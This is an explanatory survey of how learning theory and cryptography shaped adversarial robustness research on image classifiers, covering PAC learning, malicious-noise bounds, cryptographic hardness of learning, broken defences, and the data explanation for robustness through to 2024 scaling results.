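# How theoretical computer science and cryptography entered adversarial robustness research

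## Before 2018: adversarial examples, learning theory and cryptography

Adversarial robustness is the part of machine learning that deals with deliberate tampering. An attacker may tamper with the inputs to a classifier (any program that sorts inputs into categories, such as a spam filter or an image recogniser), the examples it learned from, or the training itself. The best-known case is the adversarial example, an input changed slightly, within a stated limit, so that a classifier gets it wrong. Researchers first studied such inputs in the 2000s, in spam filtering and malware detection. From 2013 they found them in image recognition, and later in speech recognition and question answering.

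Until about 2018, research on adversarial robustness was mostly experimental. One group would publish a defence, and another would publish an attack on it. Around then, learning theorists, complexity theorists and cryptographers began to prove theorems about robustness, mostly using tools from the 1980s. They asked how many training examples it takes to learn a robust classifier, whether any efficient algorithm can learn one, and whether the person who trains a model can hide a flaw in it.

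### Robust error and adversarial training

To say that a change is "slight" one has to fix a limit. For each input x, let B(x) be the perturbation set, meaning all the altered versions of x that the attacker may submit. A common choice for images lets every pixel move by at most ε, which mathematicians call a ball in the ℓ∞ norm. With brightness on a scale from 0 to 1 and ε = 0.01, no pixel changes by more than a hundredth of the scale. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, define the robust error of a classifier f as

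Pr over (x, y) [ there is an x′ in B(x) with f(x′) ≠ y ],

where x is a random input and y its correct label. If B(x) contains only x itself, this is the ordinary error. The words "there is" do all the damage. B(x) may contain astronomically many points, and one bad point among them is enough. So a classifier can have a tiny ordinary error and a robust error close to 100%: the inputs it gets wrong almost never turn up by chance, but nearly every normal input has one nearby.

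Definitions of robust error differ in which label they use, and the difference sometimes matters. *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn, 2018) opens with a definition that compares the classifier's answer with the true label of the altered input, while Schmidt and colleagues use the label of the original. Suppose inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 1, the true label is the sign, and the classifier is perfect. With ε = 0.1, an attacker can push a tenth of all inputs across zero. The robust error is then 10% if measured against the original input's label and zero if measured against the altered input's label. The two definitions agree whenever no allowed change alters the true label, as people usually assume for images.

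The standard way to train for robustness is adversarial training. Ordinary training adjusts a network's parameters θ to make the average loss small, the loss being a number that measures how wrong an answer is. Adversarial training solves a min-max problem instead:

min over θ of the average, over (x, y), of ( max over x′ in B(x) of loss(θ; x′, y) ).

The attack searches for the inner maximum. Starting from x, it computes the gradient (the direction in which the loss rises fastest), takes a small step that way, moves the result back into B(x) if it is outside, and repeats. The outer minimization then adjusts θ to reduce the loss on the altered inputs. Training alternates between these two steps over the whole training set.

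Schmidt and colleagues trained networks in this way on two standard image collections. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the network kept about 90% accuracy under attack. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten categories, the network could fit the training images fully even under attack, but it classified only 47% of attacked test images correctly. Its accuracy on unaltered test images was about 87%, which the paper prints as an error rate, apparently by mistake. The 47% figure measures accuracy against only one attack. Gradient steps find a bad x′ but not necessarily the worst one, so accuracy as defined can be lower than 47% but not higher.

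The attacks described so far alter inputs at test time, after training has fixed the classifier. Other attackers act earlier and corrupt the training data, for example by posting mislabelled pictures on a website from which a company collects its examples. The company still trains honestly, but on partly corrupted data. A dishonest trainer controls the data, the algorithm and every random choice, and gives the customer a finished model. The trainer can plant a backdoor, which lets the holder of a secret key change the model's output by slightly altering the input. The customer can inspect only the model, and in the worst case can run it only on inputs the trainer foresaw.

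### What it means to learn

Learning theory had a precise notion of success long before anybody attacked a neural network. Valiant (1984), in *A Theory of the Learnable*, wanted to do for learning what computability theory had done for calculation. In his model an unknown rule labels the inputs, nature supplies random examples, and the learner must produce a rule of its own. In the form that later became standard, the learner gets two allowances. Its rule may be wrong on a small fraction ε of future inputs, and with a small probability δ the sample may be so unlucky that the learner fails altogether. Hence the name PAC learning, for "probably approximately correct". In return the learner must succeed on any data distribution whatever. (The ε here is an error rate. By an unfortunate custom, the same letter stands for the size of a perturbation.)

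Valiant also required learning to be efficient, meaning that it runs in time bounded by a polynomial in the size of the problem. For an input of n = 100 bits, n³ is a million steps, while 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰.

Valiant uses an urn of marbles to show why random examples suffice. Suppose the urn holds at most S kinds of marble, in unknown proportions. He proves that 2h(S + ln h) random draws are enough to ensure, with probability above 1 − 1/h, that the kinds missing from the sample make up less than a fraction 1/h of the urn. For ten kinds and h = 100, that is about 2,900 draws. The bound holds whatever the proportions are, because the sample will probably include any common kind, and missing a rare one adds little to the missing fraction.

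Counting the possible rules doesn't work when there are infinitely many. *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension* (Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues, 1989) supplied the right measure for this case, building on earlier work by Vapnik and Chervonenkis in statistics. The VC dimension of a class of classifiers is the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way. For example, suppose each classifier answers "yes" inside some interval on a line and "no" outside it. Given two points, we can choose an interval that contains both, either one alone, or neither. Given three, no interval contains the outer two and leaves out the middle one, so the VC dimension is 2. For rectangles in the plane with sides parallel to the axes, it is 4.

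Their main theorem is that a class is learnable, meaning that finitely many examples are enough whatever the distribution, if and only if its VC dimension is finite. The sample complexity is the number of examples needed to reach a given error, regardless of computing time. For a class of VC dimension d, they show that the larger of (4/ε) log₂(2/δ) and (8d/ε) log₂(13/ε) examples is enough.

One of their examples is learning what counts as a "medium build" from men's heights and weights, where the true rule is a rectangle. The learner draws the smallest rectangle around the positive examples, so it can err only by leaving out a strip along one or more of the four sides. If a strip has probability ε/4, the chance that m examples all miss it is at most e^(−εm/4), so (4/ε) ln(4/δ) examples are enough. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, that is 176 men. The general formula gives about 2,250 for the same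 problem, so the theorem is a good guide to what can be learned but can considerably overestimate how much data a particular task needs.

Blumer and colleagues deliberately postponed the question of efficiency, and their first definition of learning doesn't even require the learner to be computable. Data can contain enough information for learning without there being a feasible way to extract it, and much of the later theory of robustness is about this gap.

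A proper learner must output a classifier from the class it is compared with, while an improper learner may output any classifier. Pitt and Valiant showed in 1988 that properly learning rules of the form "(a and b) or (c and d)", where each bracket may join any number of conditions, is NP-hard, so under standard assumptions no efficient algorithm can do it. But the same rule can be written as "(a or c) and (a or d) and (b or c) and (b or d)", and an efficient algorithm for learning rules of this second form was already known. An improper learner can therefore learn the original rules efficiently by outputting a rule of the second form.

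### Learning from corrupted examples

In 1985, Valiant studied a malicious-error model in which each training example has a fixed probability β of being replaced with anything an adversary chooses. The adversary knows the true rule, the distribution and the learner's internal state, and has unlimited computing power. Angluin and Laird studied a much milder kind of random noise, where each label flips independently with a probability below one half. For some classes of rules, efficient algorithms can learn at any noise rate below that limit.

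In 1988 Kearns and Li proved, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, that no learner can guarantee error below ε once an adversary controls a fraction ε/(1 + ε) of the examples. Guaranteeing 90% accuracy (ε = 0.1) therefore requires that the adversary control less than 1/11 of the examples, or about 9.1%.

The proof uses two rules, c₁ and c₂, and four inputs. Both rules accept v and reject x, but only c₁ accepts u and only c₂ accepts w. The learner requests positive and negative examples separately and must have error below ε on each kind. Within each kind, the input on which the rules differ is drawn with probability ε and the other with probability 1 − ε.

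Suppose c₁ is true. An honest positive example is u with probability ε and v otherwise. Whenever the adversary gets to replace one, it submits w. The learner therefore receives u with probability (1 − β)ε and w with probability β. If c₂ is true, the honest positives are w and v, the adversary submits u, and the two probabilities change places. They are equal when β = (1 − β)ε, that is, when β = ε/(1 + ε). The adversary plays the same trick on the negative examples. For ε = 0.1 the learner receives the following, whichever rule is true:

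| Input | Under c₁ | Under c₂ | Share of "positive" examples | Share of "negative" examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u | accept | reject | 1/11 | 1/11 |
| v | accept | accept | 9/11 | 0 |
| w | reject | accept | 1/11 | 1/11 |
| x | reject | reject | 0 | 9/11 |

Whichever label the learner gives u is wrong under one of the two rules, and u carries the full weight ε. More data doesn't help, because it only repeats the same table. An adversary with a share larger than 1/11 can create the same situation by tossing a biased coin to decide when to play honestly.

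The bound holds however much computation the learner uses and whatever form its output takes. It requires a class that contains two such rules, as every class Kearns and Li study does, and a specially constructed distribution. On easier distributions, a learner may well tolerate more corruption. At least for finite classes, a learner that finds the rule disagreeing least with a large enough sample succeeds whenever β is below ε/4, so the true limit is proportional to ε, but finding that rule may take more than polynomial time. For conjunctions ("a and b and not c"), Kearns and Li show that approaching the best tolerable rate efficiently, with conjunctions as output, is at least as hard as beating the best known approximation algorithm for set cover, a classic optimisation problem.

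People still work on these models. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) compares Valiant's adversary with one that inspects the whole sample before deciding what to corrupt. But in all this work the adversary corrupts only the training data and the test inputs stay clean, so the theorems of the 1980s did not answer the question that adversarial examples raised.

### Some cryptography

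In Kearns and Li's argument, no observer can tell the two situations apart, however much computing power it has. Modern cryptography mostly relies on a weaker condition, in which the situations differ but no efficient observer can detect the difference.

Suppose Bob wants to send Alice a secret bit, and they already share a random bit. Bob flips his message if the shared bit is 1 and leaves it alone if it is 0. An eavesdropper, Eve, sees a fair coin toss whichever message he sends. The distributions of what she sees for message 0 and message 1 are statistically indistinguishable, which means that no test can tell them apart with more than a small advantage (here none). Two distributions are computationally indistinguishable if no efficient test can do so. *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results* (Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan, 2019) defines this precisely.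 For every efficient test, the difference between the probabilities that it answers "1" on a sample from each distribution must shrink faster than one over any polynomial in the problem size.

A pseudorandom generator is an algorithm that stretches a short random string into a longer one that no efficient test can distinguish from random. If it turns 128 bits into 256, it can produce at most 2¹²⁸ of the 2²⁵⁶ possible strings, so a test with unlimited time could distinguish its output from random by trying every seed. The output is therefore computationally indistinguishable from random but statistically far from it. With such a generator, Bob and Alice can share a short seed instead of a long table of random bits.

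A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to invert on typical outputs. Most cryptography requires at least that such functions exist. The usual candidate is multiplying two primes. It is easy to compute 53 × 61 = 3,233, but finding the two primes from 3,233 takes longer, and nobody has published an efficient way to do this on ordinary computers when the primes have many hundreds of digits.

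Some one-way functions have a trapdoor, a secret that makes them easy to invert. The RSA cryptosystem uses such a function. The owner of a key publishes a product N of two primes and an exponent e, and anyone can encrypt a number x by taking the remainder when xᵉ is divided by N. With N = 33 and e = 3, the number 5 is encrypted as 26, the remainder when 125 is divided by 33. The owner, who knows the primes 3 and 11, can use them to work out the secret exponent 7. Dividing 26⁷ by 33 then leaves a remainder of 5, the original number.

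A digital signature is a tag on a message that anyone can check with a public key and only the holder of a secret key can produce. In the toy system the owner signs the message 26 with the tag 5, and anyone can cube 5 and see that 26 comes out. (Real schemes scramble the message first, because in the bare version a forger can pick a tag and compute whatever meaningless message it fits.)

Learning with errors, or LWE, is the problem of recovering a secret from noisy linear equations. For example, if the secret is (3, 5) and we count modulo 17, keeping only remainders, then 2·3 + 7·5 gives 7 and 4·3 + 1·5 gives 0. Adding an error of one to the first result and subtracting one from the second gives the published values, 8 and 16. Solving the published equations exactly then gives (4, 0) instead of the secret. Cryptographers believe the problem is hard with hundreds of unknowns, however many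 equations are available, because certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) seem to be hard. A continuous version, CLWE, uses real numbers instead of whole numbers.

### Learning as code-breaking

Valiant had noticed the link to cryptography in his first paper. If a cipher is secure against an opponent who can choose messages and see them encrypted, no efficient learner can work out the cipher from examples. So some functions that are easy to compute are infeasible to learn. Goldreich and colleagues made this rigorous in 1986 by showing that if one-way functions exist, no efficient algorithm can learn all polynomial-size circuits. But that class is very rich, and the simpler classes people wanted to learn might still be efficiently learnable.

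Kearns and Valiant (1989), in *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata*, ended much of that hope. They treated Eve as a learning algorithm. The encryption function is public, so she can pick numbers x, encrypt them, and collect as many pairs of ciphertext and plaintext as she likes. These pairs are labelled examples of the decryption function. If she could learn it efficiently from them, she could read Bob's mail.

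Suppose an efficient learner exists for a class that includes RSA decryption. An attacker who knows only N and e can choose random numbers x, encrypt each one, and label the ciphertext with the last binary digit of x. In the toy system, the ciphertext 26 gets the label 1 because its plaintext, 5, is odd. The learner turns these examples into a classifier, which the attacker can apply to an intercepted ciphertext to predict the last binary digit of the hidden message. By an earlier theorem of Alexi and colleagues, anyone who can predict that digit slightly better than by guessing can recover the entire message, so even a learner with this slight advantage would break RSA.

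Kearns and Valiant still had to show that the decryption function belongs to a simple class. They did this by putting some of the arithmetic into the input. Each example lists the ciphertext r together with the remainders of r², r⁴, r⁸ and so on. For r = 26 the list begins 26, 16, 25. The secret exponent 7 is 1 + 2 + 4, so the key holder only has to multiply these three entries, and 26 × 16 × 25 leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 33. Listing the powers doesn't help Eve, since she could compute them herself. But it allows decryption by a very shallow circuit, a Boolean formula of polynomial size, or a threshold circuit of constant depth, which the paper describes as a simplified form of neural network. A further reduction covers finite automata. Kearns and Valiant gave similar constructions based on factoring and on recognising squares modulo N. The results also apply to improper learners,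 so the method Pitt and Valiant used to get around hardness for their "or" rules does not work here.

This kind of argument is called a reduction. It shows how to turn any efficient solution of one problem into an efficient solution of another. Nearly every hardness result about robust learning also uses a reduction.

The hardness result is conditional. If an algorithm could efficiently learn this class on every distribution, it could be used to break this cryptosystem. This doesn't establish that the cryptosystem is secure, so a fast factoring algorithm would remove the support for the hardness result, though it wouldn't provide an efficient way to learn formulae. The proof also doesn't show that typical data are hard to learn from. Its examples are ciphertexts, and photographs may lack that structure, so the theorem is consistent with neural networks learning to recognise photographs. The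 theorem describes how difficulty grows as problems get larger and implies little about any fixed size. It also depends on the kind of access the learner has. Kearns and Valiant point out that finite automata become efficiently learnable if the learner may ask for the labels of inputs it chooses.

### The broken defences of 2017 and 2018

This theory had little bearing on experimental work. By 2017 researchers had published many defences against adversarial examples, and the defences kept failing. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) examined ten schemes for detecting altered images, drawn from seven papers of the preceding year. Many of the schemes missed adversarial examples even when the attacker knew nothing about the defence. All ten failed when the attacker had full access to the model and designed a loss function to fool the classifier and the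 detector together. The properties the schemes used to identify adversarial images turned out not to be intrinsic to those images.

The next wave of defences came at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference that the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes as "teeming with defense methods". Within months, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine of the conference's defences that claimed, without proof, to withstand an attacker with full access to the model. It found that seven relied on what it called obfuscated gradients.

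Standard attacks use the gradient of the loss to find changes to the input that increase it. A defence can stop these attacks by making the gradient unusable, even though the adversarial examples still exist. It can include a step with no useful derivative, such as rounding each pixel, or randomise the input so that the gradient changes with every run. It can also pass the input through so many rounds of computation that the gradient explodes or vanishes. The paper developed an attack that gets around each of these three types of defence. For rounding, the attacker computes the gradient as if the step were smooth.

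So a published figure for robust accuracy meant, in practice, accuracy against the attacks that the defence's own designers had tried. Robust error is defined over every x′ in B(x), so an experiment with a few attacks can only give a lower bound on it. Some defences did come with proofs, and *Obfuscated Gradients* left them out of its survey, but there was no agreed guarantee that a defence had to provide to be called "robust". I think this is when the subject most resembled cryptography before cryptography had definitions.

 

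Theorists entered the field at roughly this point, and some explained in their papers how practical results had motivated them. Bubeck and colleagues wrote in May 2018 that the attackers seemed to be winning the arms race. The best defence they knew of stayed below 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under very small perturbations, when ordinary accuracy was above 95%. They also observed that the theory of ordinary error was sophisticated, while the theory of robust error was still rudimentary. Schmidt and colleagues had pointed out that nobody had checked the assumption that a training set large enough for ordinary accuracy is also large enough for robustness. Degwekar and colleagues, who came to the problem as cryptographers, noted that many defences had been broken and wrote that the attacks on practical systems raised "a slew of questions in learning theory".

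Bubeck and colleagues also listed four possible explanations for why every known algorithm was vulnerable: no robust classifier exists, one exists but finding it takes too much data, one exists but finding it takes too much computing, or nobody had yet found the right algorithm. Degwekar and colleagues later worked with a refined list of five "worlds". It matters which explanation is right for a given task, because more data would help only if data is what's lacking, and continuing to propose defences in the hope that one will work makes sense only if the right algorithm is still to be found. Schmidt and colleagues argued for the data explanation, using a simple task on which robust learning provably needs many more examples than ordinary learning, while Bubeck and colleagues argued for the computing explanation.

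## From 2018: does robustness need more training data?

The argument for data started from the gap between the model's performance on training images and on test images in the CIFAR-10 experiment. Statisticians call such a gap overfitting, and the usual remedy is more examples. But the training method might equally have caused the gap, and experiments on photographs can't determine the cause because nobody knows the distribution photographs come from. Schmidt and colleagues therefore invented a distribution simple enough to analyze mathematically.

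### The Gaussian model

In the Gaussian model an input x is a list of d numbers. A fair coin decides the label y, which is +1 or −1, and then

x = yθ + noise.

Here θ is a fixed vector that the learner doesn't know, and the noise in each coordinate is an independent draw from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The two classes are round clouds of points centred on θ and −θ. θ has length √d, so its typical coordinate is about 1 in size, and σ is of order d^(1/4).

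If d = 10⁸, about the number of brightness values in a 33-megapixel colour photograph, then σ = 100, ignoring constants. Each coordinate has a signal of size 1 and noise of size 100, so it is nearly useless on its own, but there are a hundred million coordinates.

A linear classifier multiplies each coordinate of the input by a weight, adds the results to get a score, and outputs the score's sign. Scaling the weight vector w to length 1 doesn't change the outputs, so we can assume w has length 1. The score on a fresh input then has noise of size σ = 100, whatever w is. On average, the score is on the correct side of zero by w·θ = w₁θ₁ + w₂θ₂ + …, which we call the margin. The classifier is accurate if the margin is large compared with 100.

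The simplest way to learn from a single example is to multiply it by its label and point the weights w in the direction of the result, yx, which is θ plus noise. The noise is a vector of length σ√d = 10⁶, a hundred times as long as θ, so w points mostly in a meaningless direction. Yet the margin is θ·θ divided by that length, or 10⁸/10⁶ = 100, which is as large as the noise in the score. With these numbers the classifier misclassifies about 16% of new inputs, and with σ = 65 it misclassifies less than 1%. Schmidt and colleagues prove more generally that one example is enough for 99% accuracy if σ is below a suitable constant times d^(1/4).

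Now let an attacker change every coordinate by up to ε. The best attack on a linear classifier moves each coordinate by ε against the sign of its weight, which lowers the score by

ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w_d|).

The sum in brackets is the ℓ1 norm of w. A vector of length 1 spread over d coordinates has weights of about 1/√d in size, so its ℓ1 norm is about √d = 10⁴. For ε = 0.1, the attack therefore lowers the score by 1,000, ten times the margin. The change in each coordinate is only a tenth of the signal and a thousandth of the noise. But the attacker's changes all lower the score, while the noise raises it in some coordinates and lowers it in others, so it mostly cancels out.

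More examples help by raising the margin. Average yx over n examples and the noise shrinks by a factor of √n, so w points more nearly along θ and the margin grows to √n · √d/σ, here 100√n. (This holds while the averaged noise is still longer than θ.) The attack stays at about ε√d, because it depends on how widely the weights spread and hardly at all on how good they are. The margin catches up with the attack when

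√n · √d/σ ≥ ε√d, that is, when n ≥ ε²σ² = ε²√d.

For ε = 0.1, that means 100 examples, whereas one was enough for ordinary accuracy. A robust classifier exists, since using the true θ as weights gives a margin of 10⁴ and an attack can reduce it by at most 1,000, but the learner can't find it from one example. The theorem covers every ε up to 1/4, and for ε below about d^(−1/4)/4 (0.0025 in the example), one example is still enough.

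Schmidt and colleagues prove that no algorithm, whatever its computing power, can manage with far fewer examples than averaging needs. Suppose each coordinate of θ is drawn at random from a bell curve with standard deviation 1. After n examples, the best estimate of θ is a vector m, a shrunken version of the average. For anyone who has seen only those examples, a fresh positive input comes from a cloud around m and a fresh negative one from an identical cloud around −m. The attacker subtracts m from the positives and adds it to the negatives. The two clouds then coincide around zero, so no classifier can do better than a coin toss. Kearns and Li's proof about corrupted training data used the same idea of making two situations look identical.

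The attacker may do this only if no coordinate of m exceeds ε. A typical coordinate of m is about √n/σ, but the largest of d such coordinates is about √(2 ln d) times bigger. Robust error therefore stays near one half as long as n is below a constant times ε²√d / log d, where the log d comes from that largest coordinate. For d = 10⁸, the largest coordinate is about six times the typical one, and the theorem rules out learning from two examples, while averaging needs about a hundred. The guarantee is weak even at this dimension and becomes strong only for much larger d, because √d grows far faster than log d.

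The proof also shows that the same attack defeats every algorithm that learned from the same training examples, because the attacker's shift m depends on those examples and not on the classifier. Researchers had noticed something similar in practice, where adversarial images made for one network often fool another.

Taken literally, the model gives little indication of how large the effect is on real images. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers. The square root of 3,072 is about 55, so with ε = 1/4 the formula gives a requirement of three or four examples, and the dataset has 50,000 for training. Schmidt and colleagues point out that their bound could be avoided if real images are less noisy than the model assumes, or if the algorithm has some knowledge of θ built in. Their theorem shows that a shortage of data can cause adversarial examples, but not whether it does so for photographs.

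### Thresholding in the Bernoulli model

MNIST did not fit the data explanation well, since networks trained on it were already fairly robust. Schmidt and colleagues' second distribution, the Bernoulli model, suggests why. Every coordinate is either +1 or −1, like the pixels in MNIST, most of which are nearly black or nearly white. Each class has a template, θ or −θ, and each coordinate of an input matches its class's template with probability 1/2 + τ, where τ is of order d^(−1/4). For d = 10⁸ that means τ = 0.01, so a coordinate matches 51% of the time. One training example is again enough for 99% ordinary accuracy.

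Linear classifiers are as fragile here as before. Even one that uses the exact θ scores only 2τ = 0.02 per coordinate on average, so an attacker with ε above 0.02 can cancel the average score. For smaller ε, linear learners need on the order of ε²d/log d examples. When ε is about as large as τ, this is √d/log d, roughly as in the Gaussian model.

But this is easily fixed by replacing every positive coordinate with +1 and every negative one with −1 before classifying. An attacker with ε below 1 can turn a +1 into 0.1 but not into a negative number, so this thresholding step restores the original input exactly. The classifier learned from one example is then as accurate under attack as it is on unaltered inputs, for ε up to fifty times what a linear classifier can tolerate. Two tasks that are equally easy to learn in the ordinary sense can thus differ by a factor of order √d in the amount of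 data that robustness requires.

The experiments fit this account fairly well. Schmidt and colleagues trained networks on larger and larger subsets of three image collections and measured both ordinary and robust accuracy. On SVHN, which has more than 600,000 training pictures of house numbers, ordinary accuracy levelled off well before robust accuracy did. On MNIST, they replaced the network's first layer with a fixed thresholding step, and the network needed significantly fewer examples to become robust. At ε = 0.1, thresholding alone came close to the best published results. On CIFAR-10 it made no noticeable difference, as expected, because the pictures are full of intermediate shades. A defence that works on MNIST may therefore work because the pixels are black and white, and many defences of the time had little evidence beyond MNIST.

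### How large can the gap be?

Within a month of the Gaussian result, Bubeck and colleagues accepted the theorem but disputed its importance. They argued that if a robust classifier exists, a learner with unlimited time can find it from surprisingly few examples.

Suppose the learner has a list of N candidate classifiers, at least one of which is robust. For each candidate, it counts the training examples that have a nearby perturbation that the candidate misclassifies, then outputs the candidate with the lowest count. A candidate with a robust error of 10% has a chance of 0.9²⁰⁰, or about 7 in 10 billion, of having no failures on 200 examples. If the list holds a million candidates, the chance that any candidate with an error that high has no failures is below one in a thousand. A list of a trillion candidates needs only about 330 examples to keep the chance that low. The number of examples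 grows with the logarithm of N, as in ordinary learning. The theorem also covers the case where even the best candidate has some robust error δ. To come within δ′ of it, a number of examples of order (δ + δ′)/δ′² · log N is enough.

In the Gaussian model, the hard cases are about 2^d distributions, one for each pattern of plus and minus signs in θ. The logarithm of 2^d is proportional to d, so order d examples always suffice. The gap between ordinary and robust learning is therefore at most order d, while Schmidt and colleagues found a gap of order √d. Bubeck and colleagues extended the argument to infinite families of distributions by choosing a finite list of representatives, with every distribution in the family close to at least one of them. This covers data that a neural network of limited size could have generated, which is a fairly broad model of photographs.

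The two papers agree on the mathematics but differ on how much a factor of √d matters. A complexity theorist finds it acceptable because it is polynomial. In the example above, though, √d is 10,000, which may be too much for someone who has to collect the pictures. Bubeck and colleagues' learner is also impractical, since nobody can search a list of 2^d candidates even for d = 300. In the Gaussian model, averaging finds a good classifier without this search. Where no such shortcut exists, their theorem implies that the difficulty lies in computation rather than data, and their main result gives a task that is computationally hard for a broad family of algorithms. The theorem also assumes that the list of candidates is limited in size. Bounds that hold for infinite classes on every distribution came later and needed other methods.

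### Unlabelled images

If robustness needs more examples, labeling them is usually the expensive part. It's easy to scrape a million pictures from the web, but a person has to look at each one to label it. In 2019 several groups independently noticed that most of the extra examples don't need labels.

If some allowed change makes a classifier wrong, then either it was wrong already or its answer changed along the way. Hence

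robust error ≤ Pr[ f(x) ≠ y ] + Pr[ there is an x′ in B(x) with f(x′) ≠ f(x) ].

Only the first term, the ordinary error, depends on the label y, and it takes comparatively few examples to control. The second term measures how stable the answers are, and a learner can estimate it from unlabelled pictures. It also accounts for most of the robust error. In a standard adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, at most 13 of the 54 percentage points of robust error can come from the first term, according to figures cited in *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues, 2019).

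They then returned to the Gaussian model and proved that one labelled example and order ε²√d unlabelled ones are enough for a robust error of 1%. The learner builds a classifier from the labelled example, uses it to guess labels for all the other inputs, and averages as before. In the example with d = 10⁸, about 84% of the guesses are right. Each right guess adds θ and each wrong one subtracts it, so each input contributes 0.68θ on average, while the noise cancels as it did with true labels. Using a little over twice as many inputs compensates for the wrong guesses.

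Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, prove much the same for a version of the model in which ordinary learning takes n₀ examples instead of one. They also show that if only a fraction α of the unlabelled inputs is relevant to the task and the rest is noise, the learner needs 1/α times as many relevant inputs. If half the inputs are noise, it therefore needs twice as many relevant inputs and four times as many inputs in total. Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, use a different method that doesn't guess labels. It finds the direction in which the unlabelled inputs spread out most, which is roughly the line through θ and −θ, and then uses one labelled example to decide which end is positive. Their proof requires order d unlabelled inputs, far more than ε²√d.

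Carmon and colleagues tested the idea on CIFAR-10, a set of pictures that people had selected and labelled from a much larger collection called 80 Million Tiny Images. They took another 500,000 unlabelled pictures that resembled CIFAR-10 from that collection, used an ordinary network to predict their labels, and ran adversarial training on these pictures and CIFAR-10 together. The attacker could change each pixel by up to 8/255, or about 3% of the brightness scale, which has become the usual limit for CIFAR-10. Robust accuracy rose to 62.5%, from 55.4% for the best comparable method without the extra pictures, and ordinary accuracy rose from 84.9% to 89.7%. When they used the same pictures without adversarial training, robust accuracy was 0%, which suggests that the extra data improves robustness only when the training method is already designed for it.

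More pictures and better guesses at their labels might each explain part of that gain. SVHN allows a cleaner test, because it comes with 531,000 extra pictures whose labels are known. Carmon and colleagues removed those labels, guessed new ones, and gained 4 to 10 points of robust accuracy over training on the 73,000 main pictures alone. Restoring the true labels added at most one more point. Uesato and colleagues found a similar pattern on CIFAR-10 with only 4,000 labelled pictures. Robust accuracy was 32.5% with those alone, 54.1% with 32,000 unlabelled pictures added, and 55.5% when the added pictures had their true labels. They also used uncurated pictures from the web to raise the best robust accuracy they knew of, under the strongest attack then available, from 52.58% to 56.30%.

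All three groups credit the theory. Uesato and colleagues cite Schmidt and colleagues for the claim that robustness needs larger datasets, and set out to reduce the cost. Zhai and colleagues say their theorems about the Gaussian model inspired their algorithm. Carmon and colleagues, who include Schmidt, write that their theoretical findings motivate their experiments. They also had an experimental reason to expect that more data would help, because another group had gained robustness by first training a network on a larger labelled dataset. The idea that the added data could be unlabelled, however, came with a proof.

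### Generated images

Researchers next tried to do without outside pictures. *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021) argued that pictures from a generative model, a program that learns to produce images resembling its training set, add useful variety to adversarial training. Later that year, *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021) used generative models trained only on the original CIFAR-10 training pictures. Its networks reached 66.10% robust accuracy, 8.96 points above the previous best for that setting. Even unrealistic random images, drawn from a Gaussian distribution, helped. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023) switched to a newer diffusion model, which makes a picture by removing noise from a random pattern step by step, and reached 70.69%, again without outside data.

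These gains partly undermine the data explanation, even though they look like further support for it. Schmidt and colleagues' lower bound applies to any procedure that starts from n examples, including one that trains a generator on those examples and uses it to make a hundred million more. Any information about the world in the generated pictures must come from the original 50,000 pictures or from the assumptions built into the generator. If the generated pictures raise robust accuracy by nine points, then the original pictures were already sufficient for that gain, and earlier methods failed to achieve it. In terms of Bubeck and colleagues' list of explanations, this part of the shortfall came from not having the right algorithm.

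The assumptions built into the generator may matter a good deal. They are a kind of prior knowledge about images, which Schmidt and colleagues had foreseen as one of two ways around the need for more data. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) supports this. It trains classifiers to match a diffusion model's internal representations, in addition to using its pictures, and finds that this consistently improves adversarial training, so the generator contributes more than extra pictures. Outside data can also get in unnoticed. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) describes a leading model of another type that trained on a million generated pictures, selected with the help of a filter trained on 940 million images.

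### Scaling up

By 2024 the natural question was how far this could go. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained networks of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on between 5 and 100 million generated pictures of seven grades of quality. They then fitted formulas to the results. For pictures as good as real ones, one of these formulas is

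loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of parameters, D the number of training pictures, and the other letters are constants that the fit determines. More data shrinks the second term, a bigger network shrinks the first, and nothing shrinks E. With poorer pictures, E is larger. When the pictures are good, the cheapest way to improve is to increase N and D at about the same rate. The previous record holder had used too large a network and too little data. With the same computing budget, a network less than a third of the size scored about one point higher.

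Their largest network, trained on 300 million different generated pictures mixed with the original ones, reached 73.71%. The table below lists published results over six years, and every row from 2019 on allows a change of 8/255 per pixel.

| Year | Source | Extra training pictures | Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Schmidt and colleagues | none | 47% |
| 2019 | Uesato and colleagues | unlabelled, from the web | 56.3% |
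| 2019 | Carmon and colleagues | 500,000 unlabelled | 62.5% |
| 2021 | *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* | generated | 66.1% |
| 2023 | Wang and colleagues | generated | 70.7% |
| 2024 | Bartoldson and colleagues | 300 million generated | 73.7% |

The early rows slightly overstate robustness because the attacks were weaker. AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that later became the standard test, lowers the 2019 figure from 62.5% to 59.5%. Network designs and training methods also improved from row to row, along with the amount of data. Robustness still reduces ordinary accuracy. *VanillaBench* (2026) compares a selection of robust CIFAR-10 models, with robust accuracies between 27% and 64%, against ordinary networks. None matched the ordinary accuracy of a network of its own design trained without attacks, and the shortfall was 4.8 to 7.8 points where the designs corresponded directly.

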